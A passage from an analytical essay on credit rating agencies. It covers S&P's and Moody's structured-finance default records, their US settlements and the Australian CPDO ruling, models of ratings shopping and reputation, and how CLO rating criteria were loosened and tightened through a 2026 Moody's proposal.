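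S&P also chooses to keep securities in its calculation as survivors after they stop being rated. About 91% of AAA securities backed by car loans, credit cards and similar debts stop being rated within ten years, usually because they have paid off in full. If any later failed, this method understates the default rate, as it does for the withdrawn ratings in Exhibit 1.

S&P's one-year Gini ratio for structured securities was 77% in 2020, below the long-run average of 82.9% for companies, and about 63% for RMBS alone. S&P says that a slump in one sector can lower the ratio without any loss of accuracy, because highly rated securities in that sector default while low-rated ones elsewhere survive. This defence would be fair if S&P claimed only to rank securities within each sector, but it says its ratings are comparable across sectors. On that scale, an AA mortgage security that defaults while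 a BB car-loan security pays is a ranking error.

### Where the record stands

Losses on these securities are continuing. S&P's study for 2024, published in February 2025, put the default rate for structured securities at 2.7%, up from 1.3% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2022. According to a summary of the study in *EMEA Structured Finance Chart Book* (South, Farina and colleagues, 2025), 911 of the 34,243 ratings at the start of the year ended in default, 897 of them in the United States. Subprime securities and those backed by Alt-A loans (a category between prime and subprime, often with little proof of income) accounted for 85% of the defaults.

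Kaye Li (2025), *结构融资* ("Structured Finance"), from S&P's Chinese affiliate, gives a fuller account. (This Li is a rating analyst who did not write the copula paper.) Securities first rated in 2006 had a default rate of 25.0% in 2024, and those first rated in 2007 had a rate of 24.2%. Together they made up 83.3% of the year's defaults, 17 and 18 years after investors bought them. Interest shortfalls had led S&P to move many of these securities from CC to D. Only four investment-grade securities defaulted.

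These late defaults barely affect the AAA default record. If a security was rated AAA in January 2007, had fallen to CC by 2010 and defaulted in 2024, S&P counts the default in the CC rate, which was 57.9% that year. The default would count toward the AAA rate only in the 18th year after January 2007, and S&P's tables stop at the tenth.

New securities with good records are lowering the average. The five-year AAA default rate fell from 3.65% in the study for 2019 to 3.49% in the study for 2024. At that pace, it would take most of a century to reach the corporate rate of 0.34%, so the crisis will keep the long-run figure higher than it would otherwise be.

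S&P also publishes a five-year AAA default rate based only on the most recent five years, which no longer include 2005 to 2007. At the end of 2022 the rate was 0.06%, a third of the 0.18% that McGraw-Hill showed its investors.

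## Court findings and settlements: why a public record did not discipline the agencies

An agency that inflates its ratings risks losing investors' trust when the defaults appear in its published record, but this risk did little to restrain S&P or Moody's before 2007. Prosecutors and judges later obtained emails, committee minutes and model settings, and found commercial pressure and modelling errors that the default statistics of the time could not have revealed.

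### What S&P acknowledged

In February 2015, S&P and its parent company, McGraw Hill Financial, agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over S&P's ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, half was a federal civil penalty and half went to the states and the District, including $210 million for California. McGraw Hill Financial (2015) announced a separate payment of $125 million to CalPERS, California's public pension fund, over ratings of three investment vehicles.

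As part of the settlement, S&P acknowledged a set of facts, some of which concern CDO Evaluator, the software it used to rate CDOs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on S&P, the head of the global CDO group set commercial goals for an update in 2004. He wanted it to have little effect on CDOs of speculative-grade assets, to protect that business, and to raise ratings by two or three grade steps on investment-grade deals, where S&P wanted more market share. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he expected S&P to lose business over them.

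S&P planned to release the new version in July 2005 and told several investment banks about it beforehand. One bank replied that the old version gave S&P the "best" results of the big three agencies for certain pools of low-rated assets, and that S&P would lose this advantage. Within two days, the manager then in charge of the group reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

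In November 2006 the head of the S&P team monitoring mortgage securities circulated a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals that S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated tranche. In February 2007 her team recommended public warnings of possible downgrades on tranches from about 30 deals and internal monitoring of about 20 more. Five days later a committee that included staff who rated new deals issued warnings on tranches from only 11 deals.

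By June, analysts had rerun all 18,000 subprime ratings that S&P had issued since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, seriously overdue loans exceeded the entire cushion against losses on average. S&P announced warnings on 612 classes of securities on 10 July and began mass downgrades two days later. Until then, it had kept rating CDOs built from these securities without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its staff expected.

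Hardly any structured securities defaulted in 2006, so default counts showed nothing wrong. S&P's own staff were reading the payment records of the underlying loans, which did show signs of trouble.

The settlement contains no finding that S&P broke the law, and the case never went to trial. Officials described S&P's admissions more strongly than the agreed text does. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, Attorney General Eric Holder says S&P admitted that executives had complained that it refused, for business reasons, to downgrade. In the agreed text, several colleagues say the head of the monitoring team made that complaint, but just after the February decision she had written that she was "fine with where we are". S&P acknowledged much clearer evidence of commercial influence on its CDO model than on its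 downgrades.

### Moody's unpublished standard

Moody's settled in January 2017 for $863,791,823, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The federal penalty was $437.5 million, and 21 states and the District of Columbia shared the rest. Moody's (2017) emphasized that the agreement contained no finding of a violation of law or admission of liability, and said it stood behind the integrity of its ratings.

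Moody's acknowledged that it had departed from a published standard. Alongside its idealized default rates, it publishes an expected loss for each grade, which reflects both how often defaults happen and how much investors lose in them. In March 2004 an internal memo warned that Moody's "may not be able to compete" in synthetic CDOs, which use derivatives to copy the performance of debts, if it kept its standard for Aaa. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on Moody's, a committee responded in April by allowing a looser limit, the geometric mean of the targets for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down. The committee decided not to announce the change.

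Over ten years, Moody's table allows an expected loss of 0.0055% for Aaa and 0.055% for Aa1. The geometric mean of these limits is about 0.017%, just over three times the Aaa limit. In 2006 Moody's also let its structured finance groups use the ordinary average, which is 5.5 times the Aaa limit. These losses are small, and Moody's later put the effect of the geometric mean at about half a grade step. But the looser limit let some tranches receive an Aaa rating with less protection against losses than the published standard required.

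The committee argued in its minutes that the Aaa target was far more conservative, compared with the historical default rates of companies, than the target for any other grade. Moody's had indeed set its top targets below the historical rates. However, the committee was using the public default record of companies to relax a limit for securities whose risk depended mainly on correlation, and that record offered little test of correlation at the top of the scale.

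Moody's built the looser limit into CDOROM, its publicly available rating model, but an outside user could not readily have noticed it. Many of the banks arranging CDOs knew about the change, but Moody's did not announce it to the wider market. By May 2007 Moody's was rating CDO-squareds that held some of these Aaa tranches. It began to assume a higher default probability for those tranches because they had met only the looser limit, while investors continued to see the original Aaa rating.

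From 2001, Moody's analysts rated mortgage securities with a tool that did not calculate expected losses for tranches below Aaa, although the company said that its ratings measured expected loss. The tool was meant to reproduce the results of an older model that did calculate them. In October 2007 a senior manager reported that an initial check had found the ratings "4 notches off" (four steps on the rating scale).

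Moody's also changed its correlation assumptions in 2004 and 2005, as CDOs were becoming more concentrated in mortgage securities. In its tests, the new assumptions and models produced lower expected losses for two CDOs of mortgage securities, similar losses for a CDO with mixed assets, and higher losses for a CDO-squared. According to a February 2005 email, the change had apparently "made us more competitive". Moody's did not admit choosing the assumptions for that reason, and the higher result for the CDO-squared is some evidence that it did not.

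### A new AAA product with no default history

The two settlements left open whether the ratings were unreasonable. An Australian court ruled on that question for the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product so new that it had no default record. Greenacre and O'Connor, in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*, report that 13 local councils in New South Wales bought AAA-rated CPDOs between November 2006 and June 2007. The notes then fell to less than 10% of their purchase price.

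The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the CPDO in 2006. An investor lent money for ten years, and the CPDO used it to back the credit default swaps it sold. In these contracts, the seller insures the buyer against a company's default in return for a regular premium, called the spread, which is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The swaps covered the companies in one American and one European market index, for up to 15 times the investor's money. At the full 15 times and a spread of 36 basis points, the premiums came to 5.4% of the investment each year.

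If spreads rose, the swaps already sold lost value. A five-year contract loses about 4.5 times the increase, so a rise of ten basis points would cost nearly 7% of the investment at full leverage. The CPDO replaced its contracts every six months, which locked in the loss but also brought in higher premiums on the new contracts. If spreads then fell back towards their average, the CPDO recovered. ABN Amro compared the strategy to a gambler's doubling the bet after each loss, although the CPDO's leverage had a limit. If the value of the assets fell below 10% of the investment, the CPDO closed and the investor lost nearly everything.

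S&P would rate a CPDO AAA if it defaulted in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures, or 728 in a typical run of 100,000. The rating therefore depended on the simulation's inputs, which the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012) goes through one by one.

| Input | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's AAA case | What the court found |
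|---|---|---|---|
| Starting spread | 36 basis points | 36 basis points | Accurate at first, but 31.85 by September 2006 |
| Long-run average spread | 100 | 40 for one year, then 80 | 100 was nearly double the actual average; limiting 40 to one year was arbitrary |
| Volatility of spreads | 25% | 15% | Actual figure about 28% |
| Speed of return to the average | 40% | 40% | Neither optimistic nor a stress test |
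| Assumed gain from replacing contracts | 7% | 7% | Defensible, but without it the rating fell below BBB |

S&P's most serious error was its volatility assumption. It had started at 35%, as it had for another product tied to the same indices, but at that level the CPDO could not reach AAA with ABN Amro's other inputs. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing five times that actual volatility had been 15%. S&P believed this and did not do the simple calculation that would have shown it was nearly twice as high. Justice Jagot found that without this error S&P could not have rated the CPDO AAA on any reasonable basis.

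S&P also assumed that spreads would stay at 40 basis points for one year and then average 80. If they stayed at 40 for two years instead, the CPDO failed the AAA test. S&P knew this, and the judge found no rational basis for choosing one year over two except that one year produced the desired rating.

The model had a flaw familiar from mortgage securities. It treated spreads and defaults as independent, although a worsening economy raises both. A higher long-run spread therefore improved the CPDO's simulated performance by bringing in more premiums without more defaults. S&P did assume worse-than-normal defaults for 18 months instead of six, which the judge accepted as a reasonable stress. But neither S&P nor ABN Amro included the cost of companies being downgraded without defaulting. When potential investors asked about this, ABN Amro kept the question from S&P because it feared opening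 "a can of worms".

S&P rated a later Australian version using modelling from a month earlier. Spreads had since fallen, and with the correct starting spread that version would have failed the AAA test even under S&P's other assumptions.

S&P appealed, and three judges unanimously upheld the findings that it had breached a duty of care and misled investors, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). UNSW's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* reports the appeal court's reasoning that S&P knew potential investors would rely on its opinion. The Federal Court of Australia says the original judgment is believed to be the first against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct.

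Checking this rating against default statistics would have been impractical, because ruling out a default rate above 0.728% would have required about 410 independent CPDOs that all survived for ten years.

Moody's also rated CPDOs. According to an August 2010 SEC report, a Moody's analyst discovered in early 2007 that a coding error had raised the model's results for certain CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 grade steps. A rating committee in Europe then voted against changing the published ratings, partly because it feared for Moody's business reputation. The SEC declined to bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether US law applied to conduct in Europe.

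### Issuer payment and ratings shopping

Agencies sold their ratings to investors until the late 1960s, then began charging issuers (the companies and arrangers that sell the debt). Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that investors could pass on a published rating to others who had not paid for it, so subscriptions no longer covered the growing cost of producing ratings. Issuers were willing to pay because a rating helped them sell their debt, and they could give the agency private information. By 2011, issuers were paying for about 99% of outstanding NRSRO ratings.

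An issuer can also shop for ratings by collecting opinions from several agencies and hiring the one with the most favourable view. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each estimate a security's grade without bias, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one grade step. The highest of the three estimates will on average be 0.85 of a step too generous. If the errors are twice as large, as they might be for a complicated CDO, the inflation also doubles. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009).

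Ratings shopping also weakens the threat from a poor default record, because the people who choose the agency do not suffer the losses. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, adds that rules on what institutions may buy make a rating valuable as a "regulatory license" even if it contains no information. He contrasts this with the older view that agencies survive because investors trust them. His claim that ratings provide little or no information is too strong for corporate ratings, given their default record. But his account explains how an agency can keep selling ratings after a disastrous run of forecasts.

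### When honest ratings pay

*Rating the Raters* (2009), by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, models an agency that can earn a fee now by giving a bad product a good rating, but doing so risks its reputation and the income that depends on it. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

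A simplified example shows why the share matters. Suppose an agency earns $10 million a year from ordinary company ratings and is also offered one complex deal a year. Half of these deals are bad, and an honest agency turns those down. If the agency gives a bad deal a top rating, there is a 10% chance that the deal fails and the agency loses all its income from the next year onwards. The agency values a dollar a year from now at 90 cents today.

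If the fee for a complex deal is $5 million, an honest agency expects to earn $12.5 million a year, and its income from next year onwards is worth $112.5 million today. Rating a bad deal highly would earn the agency $5 million but cost it an expected $11.25 million, so it does better by rating honestly. If the fee is $40 million, the future income is worth $270 million and the expected cost rises to $27 million, which is less than the fee. Above a fee of about $16 million, the agency does better by rating bad deals highly.

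An agency's incentive to rate honestly also depends on how likely bad deals are to fail and how soon the failures come to light. If only 5% of bad deals fail, as might happen in a housing boom, honest rating stops being the more profitable choice at a fee of just under $6 million. If 10% still fail but the failures take five years to come to light, the break-even fee is about $8 million. Mortgage securities had both problems, since few failed while house prices were rising and losses took years to count as defaults. According to the FCIC, structured products grew from 33% of Moody's revenue in 2000 to 44% in 2006.

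A long public record does not necessarily keep forecasters honest. S&P's and Moody's good record on company bonds made their ratings valuable to arrangers of complex products, which made it more profitable for the agencies to misuse the trust that record had earned.

### Did incentives bend the ratings?

The emails are evidence of pressure, but not of how much it changed the ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang tried to measure the effect in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) by comparing the size of the AAA tranche in 916 CDOs with the size that a leading agency's own model implied. The agency often adjusted the result in the arranger's favour, and made larger adjustments when the model implied a smaller AAA tranche. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

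CDOs with large adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. An analyst may legitimately adjust for something the model leaves out, but if that were the main reason for the adjustments, the two groups should have performed about equally well. Griffin and Tang conclude that, after allowing for the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

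The evidence on mortgage securities is mixed. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery studied subprime and Alt-A deals issued from 2001 to 2007. Deals with riskier loans had smaller shares of highly rated securities, so the ratings did contain information. But after adjusting for loan risk, standards declined from early 2005 to mid-2007, when the market was at its peak. Among deals with similar ratings, those with many poorly documented loans did worse, including deals issued before the crisis years. Commercial pressure could explain the falling standards, but so could analysts' sincere belief that house prices would keep rising.

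Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn looked for the effect in corporate ratings in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch grew into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's, it gained more market share in some industries than in others. Where it gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang later disputed this, finding no link between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for differences between industries. The case that incentives distorted ratings is therefore much stronger for CDOs than for companies.

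### 177 accounting frauds

A study of 177 accounting frauds from 1999 to 2018 found that S&P, which issuers pay, was better at spotting trouble than Egan-Jones, which investors pay for most of its ratings. This suggests that issuer payment is not always harmful. Huang, Wang and Pepa Kraft identified the frauds from SEC enforcement releases and settled class actions, and chose companies that both agencies had rated. They then tested whether each agency's downgrades and other negative actions improved a prediction model that already used accounting data, share returns, short selling, analysts' recommendations and credit default swap spreads.

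The basic model classified only 54% of companies correctly. Adding S&P's actions raised correct classifications by 2.5% and reduced both the number of honest companies wrongly flagged and the number of frauds missed. Adding Egan-Jones's actions raised correct classifications by 1.01% but slightly increased the number of frauds missed. S&P's first negative action also came 83 to 121 days earlier on average.

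Huang and Wang attribute the difference to private information. Companies that hire S&P sign confidentiality agreements with it, show it budgets and loan contracts, and let its analysts meet their executives. An outside agency has to work mainly from public documents.

The lead of about three to four months is the more useful result, because fraud is rare and S&P's actions improve the model's accuracy only slightly. The basic model wrongly flagged 46% of honest companies and missed 38% of fraudulent ones. If 1% of companies were committing fraud, it would flag about 462 of every 1,000, and only six of those would be frauds.

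The study is not evidence that the agencies' CDO ratings were honest. Most companies each provide only a small part of S&P's income, and fraud produces a public scandal that a reader can trace to a particular rating. Both conditions favour honesty in the reputation model. But CDO arrangers were fewer and brought repeat business, and outsiders found their products much harder to assess.

### What the audits found

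The Australian court could judge S&P's model without waiting for defaults. Anyone with the index data could have calculated in 2006 that volatility was about 28%, and anyone with the model could have extended the low-spread period to two years or updated the starting spread. Moody's internal minutes also showed its looser Aaa limit more than four years before the agency stopped using it. Each of these checks concerned how an agency had produced its forecast, so it could reveal a faulty rating before any defaults occurred.

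The experts in the Australian case agreed that, to rate a CPDO, a competent agency had to model both the conditions it expected and conditions that were "exceptional but plausible". They accepted that agencies could reasonably differ about how extreme the exceptional conditions should be. An audit based on this standard can show that a forecast lacks adequate support, but it cannot determine the correct probability. It would also have been less decisive about house prices, where the main mistake was misjudging how likely a nationwide fall was.

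Auditors also need access to the details of a rating model. Moody's published its CDO model, but users still could not readily see the looser limit inside it. The details came out through government investigations and lawsuits, after investors had lost their money. Justice Jagot gave her judgment in November 2012, six years after S&P had rated the notes.

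## Corporate loan securities since 2009: setting the extreme case without data on it

Collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) had the same kind of tranches as the mortgage CDOs and were rated by the same agencies, but their senior investors lost no principal in the crisis. A CLO buys loans to companies, most of them speculative grade, and a manager trades the loans during the first few years. Trend's *Fitch assigns 'AAAsf' to Neuberger Berman's $500 million CLO 65* describes a recent example. The CLO's borrowers average a B rating, and the five largest can make up at most 12.5% of the pool. Almost 99% of the pool is first-lien loans, whose lenders have the first claim on the borrower's assets. Fitch rated one of the senior notes AAA. As with mortgage securities, that rating is mainly a forecast that the loans will not default together.

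### A clean record at the top

According to Invesco's *The role of CLOs in a diversified portfolio*, Moody's data for 1993 to 2025 contain no principal default on a CLO tranche rated Aaa or Aa. One A tranche defaulted, through a distressed exchange in July 2009. Ba tranches did worst, with about 2% impaired. Invesco, an asset manager, puts the CLO market at more than $1.2 trillion, about two-thirds of it AAA, so the record for the top rating now applies to roughly $800 billion of debt.

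Losses have begun to appear in the most junior notes. 9fin (2026) reports the first two "defaults" among European CLO tranches issued since the crisis. In both cases, holders accepted less than they were owed in exchange for quick repayment.

How much the AAA notes' clean record proves depends on how close losses came to reaching them. Suppose the tranches below the AAA notes make up 36% of a CLO. Swedroe (2026), in *Are CLO BB Notes Misrated?*, says that modellers typically assume lenders recover 70% of a defaulted loan. At that rate, a pool that matched the 2009 default rate for speculative-grade companies, 9.89%, would have lost about 3% of its value, and three such years in a row would have brought the loss to about 8%. A 9% cushion would have been enough to pay the AAA investors in full, so the clean record doesn't show whether 36% is too much protection, or how much of it an agency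 could safely give up.

### Why the senior tranches held

One explanation is that the agencies knew this collateral better, because they had a long record of companies failing together in recessions and no comparable record for subprime mortgages. This knowledge probably explains why the middle tranches of CLOs did so much better than those of mortgage pools, since the threat to middle tranches is an ordinary recession.

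Invesco also credits diversification, because a CLO usually holds hundreds of loans across many industries and regions. Diversification can't be the whole answer, since mortgage pools were spread out too. A recession affects companies in different industries at the same time, but their loans don't all depend on a single price in the way that mortgages depend on house prices.

The structure probably mattered more. CLOs are backed directly by loans, as were the AAA mortgage tranches that lost little, whereas the CDOs that collapsed held tranches of other pools. CLOs also have coverage tests, which protect the senior notes by using cash that would have gone to junior investors to repay them if the loans lose too much value compared with the debt they support.

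Government support helped as well. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to near zero in 2008 and again in 2020, which lowered the payments on floating-rate loans like those CLOs hold. In March 2020 it also announced that it would buy corporate bonds. No comparison separates the effect of this support from the strength of the CLOs. An investor who uses the record as a forecast therefore assumes that the next rescue will be about as quick and as large.

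### How S&P sets the AAA scenario

After the financial crisis, S&P built the economic slumps described in its rating definitions into its method for rating corporate CDOs and CLOs. GlobalCapital's *S&P updates criteria, CDOs on negative watch* reports that AAA debt would have to withstand default rates like those of the Great Depression, and BBB debt the worst default rates of the previous 28 years. S&P revised the method in June 2019 and explained it in unusual detail in a published reply to its critics.

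For each grade, S&P sets a scenario default rate, the share of the pool that it assumes will default in the slump tied to that grade. It then simulates the CLO's cash flows to find the break-even default rate, the largest share of the pool that can default with the tranche still paid in full. A tranche can be rated AAA if its break-even rate is at least as high as the AAA scenario rate. S&P Global Ratings (2019) gives different kinds of evidence for the BBB and AAA scenarios.

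| | BBB scenario | AAA scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Slump it represents | Moderate | Extreme, like the Great Depression |
| Evidence for horizons up to four years | Worst default rates since 1981 | Studies of bond defaults in the Depression and around the First World War |
| Evidence for five years and longer | Worst default rates since 1981 | The same targets as before, supported by a regression run on Depression conditions |

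The BBB figures are observed default rates. For each rating and horizon, S&P takes the highest rate of any cohort since 1981, even if the cohorts come from different slumps. For B companies, the highest three-year rate came from the cohort that began in September 2000, and the highest seven-year rate from the one that began in June 1998.

For the AAA figures, S&P relies on historical studies for horizons of up to four years, such as W. Braddock Hickman's study of US corporate bonds in the first half of the twentieth century. For longer horizons, it first estimated how default rates for BB and B companies since 1981 had moved with four variables: growth in real output, the volatility of share prices, the gap between ten-year and one-year Treasury yields, and the gap between yields on Baa and Aaa corporate bonds. It then put in the actual values of those variables for four ten-year periods,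 beginning in 1928, 1929, 1930 and 1931. For B-rated assets over five years, for example, this gave a projected default rate of 45% to 60%.

Finally, S&P tuned its simulation model, CDO Evaluator, to produce the targets for a standard pool of 105 equal loans in 23 industries. It adjusted the loans' default rates and the rating quantiles, which set how unlikely the modeled outcome is for each grade. The correlation assumption stayed constant over time and uniform across many industries. S&P chose the joint outcome for the AAA scenario first and then fitted the model to it, whereas agencies had derived the scenario for mortgage CDOs from estimated correlations. S&P says its approach reduces its dependence on the model.

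This improves on the practice before 2007 because an outsider can see the joint forecast and dispute it. But a range of 45% to 60% is still wide. If lenders recovered 40% of each defaulted loan in such a slump, the AAA tranche would need a cushion of 27% at the low end and 36% at the high end, ignoring interest. On a $500 million pool, that difference determines whether $45 million of debt counts as AAA.

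The true uncertainty is wider than that range. All four periods include the years from 1931 to 1938, so the four projections cover the same depression with slightly different starting dates. The regression also extrapolates far beyond its data, since US output fell more than six times as far in the Depression as in the worst recession it covers. A relationship that holds for small falls in output might weaken in a large one, or defaults might rise much faster once banks began to fail. S&P concedes that the regression has "inherent limits" because there was no extreme stress after 1981.

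### The 2019 dispute

The revision slightly lowered the scenario default rates for typical CLOs, including the AAA rate. GlobalCapital's *S&P to ease CLO and CDO ratings methodology* reported that S&P wanted its tools to reflect years of data in which its models had predicted more defaults than occurred. Some market participants objected that those years contained no information about extreme stress. They pointed out that speculative-grade companies had done better in the past decade than in the worst periods on record, so the decade was probably closer to a modest, BB-type slump.

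S&P agreed, replying that the BBB scenario remained tied to the worst default rates since 1981 and that it had used the latest recession only to adjust the BB scenario. That is a proper use of the data, but the lower AAA figure still needs support from another source.

The objectors were right that a calm decade is weak evidence about extreme slumps. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a Depression-scale slump starting in any year is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Ten years without one have a 90% chance at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one, so they should raise the analyst's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 55%. They provide even less evidence about how many B-rated companies would fail once such a slump began, which is the number the AAA scenario requires.

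S&P defended the lower AAA rate by redefining the pool to which the target applied. Under the old criteria, the AAA target applied to a very diversified pool. Real CLOs were less diversified and received higher scenario rates, so the target worked as a minimum. The new criteria applied the same target to a pool resembling a typical CLO, so it became an average, with some CLOs above it and others below. As a result, a typical AAA tranche needed slightly less protection.

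Calibrating to the kind of pool that investors buy has some merit, but the projections come from the default rates of all rated BB and B companies. A single pool of 105 loans can do worse than that very large group by chance. If each loan independently had a 50% chance of defaulting in the slump, the share defaulting would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and about half of all pools would do worse than the average. The new reading of the target leaves less room for this than the old one did.

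S&P also argued that the spread of its projections supported the decrease. This is its weakest argument, because a range of 45% to 60% fits the old AAA rate just as well as a slightly lower one. AAA securities are supposed to survive the extreme case, so uncertainty about how bad that case would be is a reason to keep the higher rate.

Other critics objected to the timing, because companies had borrowed more and a larger share of their loans was "covenant-lite", meaning that lenders had given up regular checks on the borrower's finances. S&P answered that its definitions don't change with the credit cycle. That principle is sound, but it rules out loosening the definitions after good years as firmly as tightening them before bad ones. S&P added that its recovery ratings already reflect weaker loan terms, but those ratings estimate what lenders get back after a default, and critics were partly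 complaining that such companies might default more often.

The critics wanted stricter correlation settings because defaults cluster more in a downturn. S&P called its correlation assumptions qualitative but reasonable, and said it calibrates correlation, default rates and quantiles together. This is a fair answer for the standard pool, where the target fixes the outcome whatever the correlation. But for a pool concentrated in a few industries, the correlation setting still determines how much extra protection the model requires.

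Commenters noticed that even some of the observed maximum default rates behind the BBB scenario were lower than in the 2009 criteria. S&P explained that it now used worldwide data, whereas before it had counted only companies in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It called the difference immaterial, but adding companies to a cohort can lower its peak default rate even though the slump itself was the same.

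S&P published the final criteria with no substantive change in response to the comments. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Commenting on Criteria*, the agency normally publishes written comments but uses them at its sole discretion.

### The pandemic as a test

The next slump came nine months later. S&P Global Ratings (2021) reports that by the middle of 2020 nearly a third of the corporate ratings in US CLO pools, by value, had been downgraded. Griffin and Nickerson (2020) calculated that S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the collateral between March and August but only 2% of the CLO tranches by value, or 5.5% including those under review for downgrade.

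Griffin and Nickerson tested several innocent explanations for the gap and found no evidence that the agencies' models concentrated the extra risk in junior tranches, that the downgrades of companies had been too harsh compared with market prices, or that CLOs had built up extra cushions before the pandemic. They did find signs that managers traded in ways that made their CLOs look safer, and that the agencies relied on considerations outside their models. Based on reported values, 8% of AAA tranches no longer met S&P's modelling criteria.

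S&P Global Ratings (2020) had said in April that it might depart from the model and adjust CLO ratings by judgement as the companies' ratings changed. Its restraint looks justified, since corporate defaults rose in 2020 but stayed well below the 2009 rate. Kerschner, Struc and Chen (2026), in *Demystifying recent rating agency methodology changes for CLOs*, report a popular statistic from S&P data, that about 95% of AAA tranches have kept their rating to maturity. Some of that stability came from analysts' decisions to override a model, as in this episode, so it is weaker evidence than the absence of defaults.

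In 2021 S&P ran its own stress test, in which up to 20% of the loans defaulted and up to 40% had ratings in the CCC range. More than 90% of AAA notes fell by at most one notch, and none fell below A+. These results are reassuring about a severe recession, but even the harshest case had less than half the default rate that S&P projects for B-rated assets in a depression.

### Loosening, tightening and loosening again

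Rating standards for corporate CDOs and CLOs have eased before, after good years. GlobalCapital's *S&P's New CDO Rating Model* (2006) gives Barclays Capital's estimates of what a new S&P model would require in March 2006. By these estimates, the cushion needed below an AAA tranche fell by about a third, from 4.70% to 3.20% for a five-year portfolio and from 7.10% to 4.90% for a ten-year one.

During the crisis the agencies became stricter instead. Moody's put $100 billion of CLO tranches on review for downgrade and expected junior AAA and AA tranches to fall by two to four grade steps on average, according to GlobalCapital's *Moody's hits CLOs with $100bn global review for downgrade*. It later reversed many of the cuts, and GlobalCapital's *Moody's Upgrades CLOs* puts the value of the upgraded CLOs at an estimated 287 billion. The senior tranches had received their payments throughout, so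 the tightening looks excessive in hindsight, though it may have been reasonable when nobody knew how the recession would end.

Moody's eased its method again in 2020. It had been marking down companies with negative outlooks before calculating a CLO's risk, and in October it proposed to stop, citing a much longer history of company ratings. Moody's *Global CLO Webinar* (2020) estimated that about 8% of its roughly 7,000 CLO tranches would rise by one step. In December, Creditflux's *Moody's considers upgrading 188 US CLO tranches* (2020) reported the first reviews for upgrade.

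Commercial pressure may have contributed to the change. S&P Global found that Moody's share of CLO ratings had fallen to multiyear lows beforehand and partly recovered afterwards. In the first seven months of 2021, 67% of new US CLOs hired only one agency, so an agency passed over for a rival could lose the whole fee. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and the longer ratings history was a legitimate reason to reconsider the rule.

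### The Moody's proposal of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Moody's proposed another revision. Moody's Ratings' *Collateralized Loan Obligations (CLOs)* (2026) lists two main changes. The first alters the default probability stresses, which raise assumed defaults above the expected level when the model calculates losses. The second adds a model based on the loans a CLO actually holds, to supplement the existing analysis, which relies mainly on the limits in the CLO's documents. According to 9fin, up to a third of the tranches below AAA in the United States and Europe could rise by one or two grade steps.

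According to Kerschner and colleagues, who invest in CLOs at the asset manager Janus Henderson, Moody's made the change because it had assembled a larger set of default data and concluded that actual CLO portfolios had defaulted less often than it had assumed. They describe the change as a recalibration to match observed performance, not a loosening of underwriting standards.

Their argument is good for the ordinary default rate, since a model that has predicted too many defaults for years should have its baseline lowered. But a stress scenario is meant to cover conditions worse than those in the data, and fewer defaults in ordinary years are not evidence that those conditions would be milder. An agency that scales its extreme case from its ordinary one will lower both when it corrects the ordinary one, unless it decides separately to leave the extreme case alone.

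The proposal would also affect the top grade, even though existing Aaa tranches cannot be upgraded. Kerschner and colleagues expect AA tranches to have the most room to rise. A tranche that moves from Aa1 to Aaa because of a new method has the same cushion as before, so the cushion required for an Aaa has shrunk.

Modelling the actual loans is easier to defend because it uses better information. But the older approach had a built-in margin of safety, since documents usually allow a manager to hold a riskier pool than the current one. Griffin and Nickerson's finding about trading in 2020 is a reason to keep some of that margin.

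Most of the reported reactions came from people who would benefit from the changes or be paid to adapt to them. Kerschner and colleagues expect higher ratings to attract more buyers. Lawyers told 9fin that they were writing extra flexibility into new CLO documents to allow for the Moody's changes and a similar revision by Fitch. Fitch's revision took effect in June and could raise 5% to 15% of its CLO ratings. According to Structured Credit Investor's *Fitch updates CLO rating method to reflect growth of non-bankruptcy default events* (2026), Fitch might gain market share in the middle tranches. The asset manager PGIM was more cautious. Its *CLOs Uncovered* (2026) reported a rising number of impaired BB tranches and shrinking cushions in the middle of the structure, as the agencies were preparing upgrades there.

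Comments closed on 6 July. Moody's normally publishes its final methodology before a brief account of the comments, as Moody's *Methodologies and models* explains, so outsiders see the objections only after the decision. Moody's had still not finalized the change when Kerschner and colleagues wrote on 30 July.

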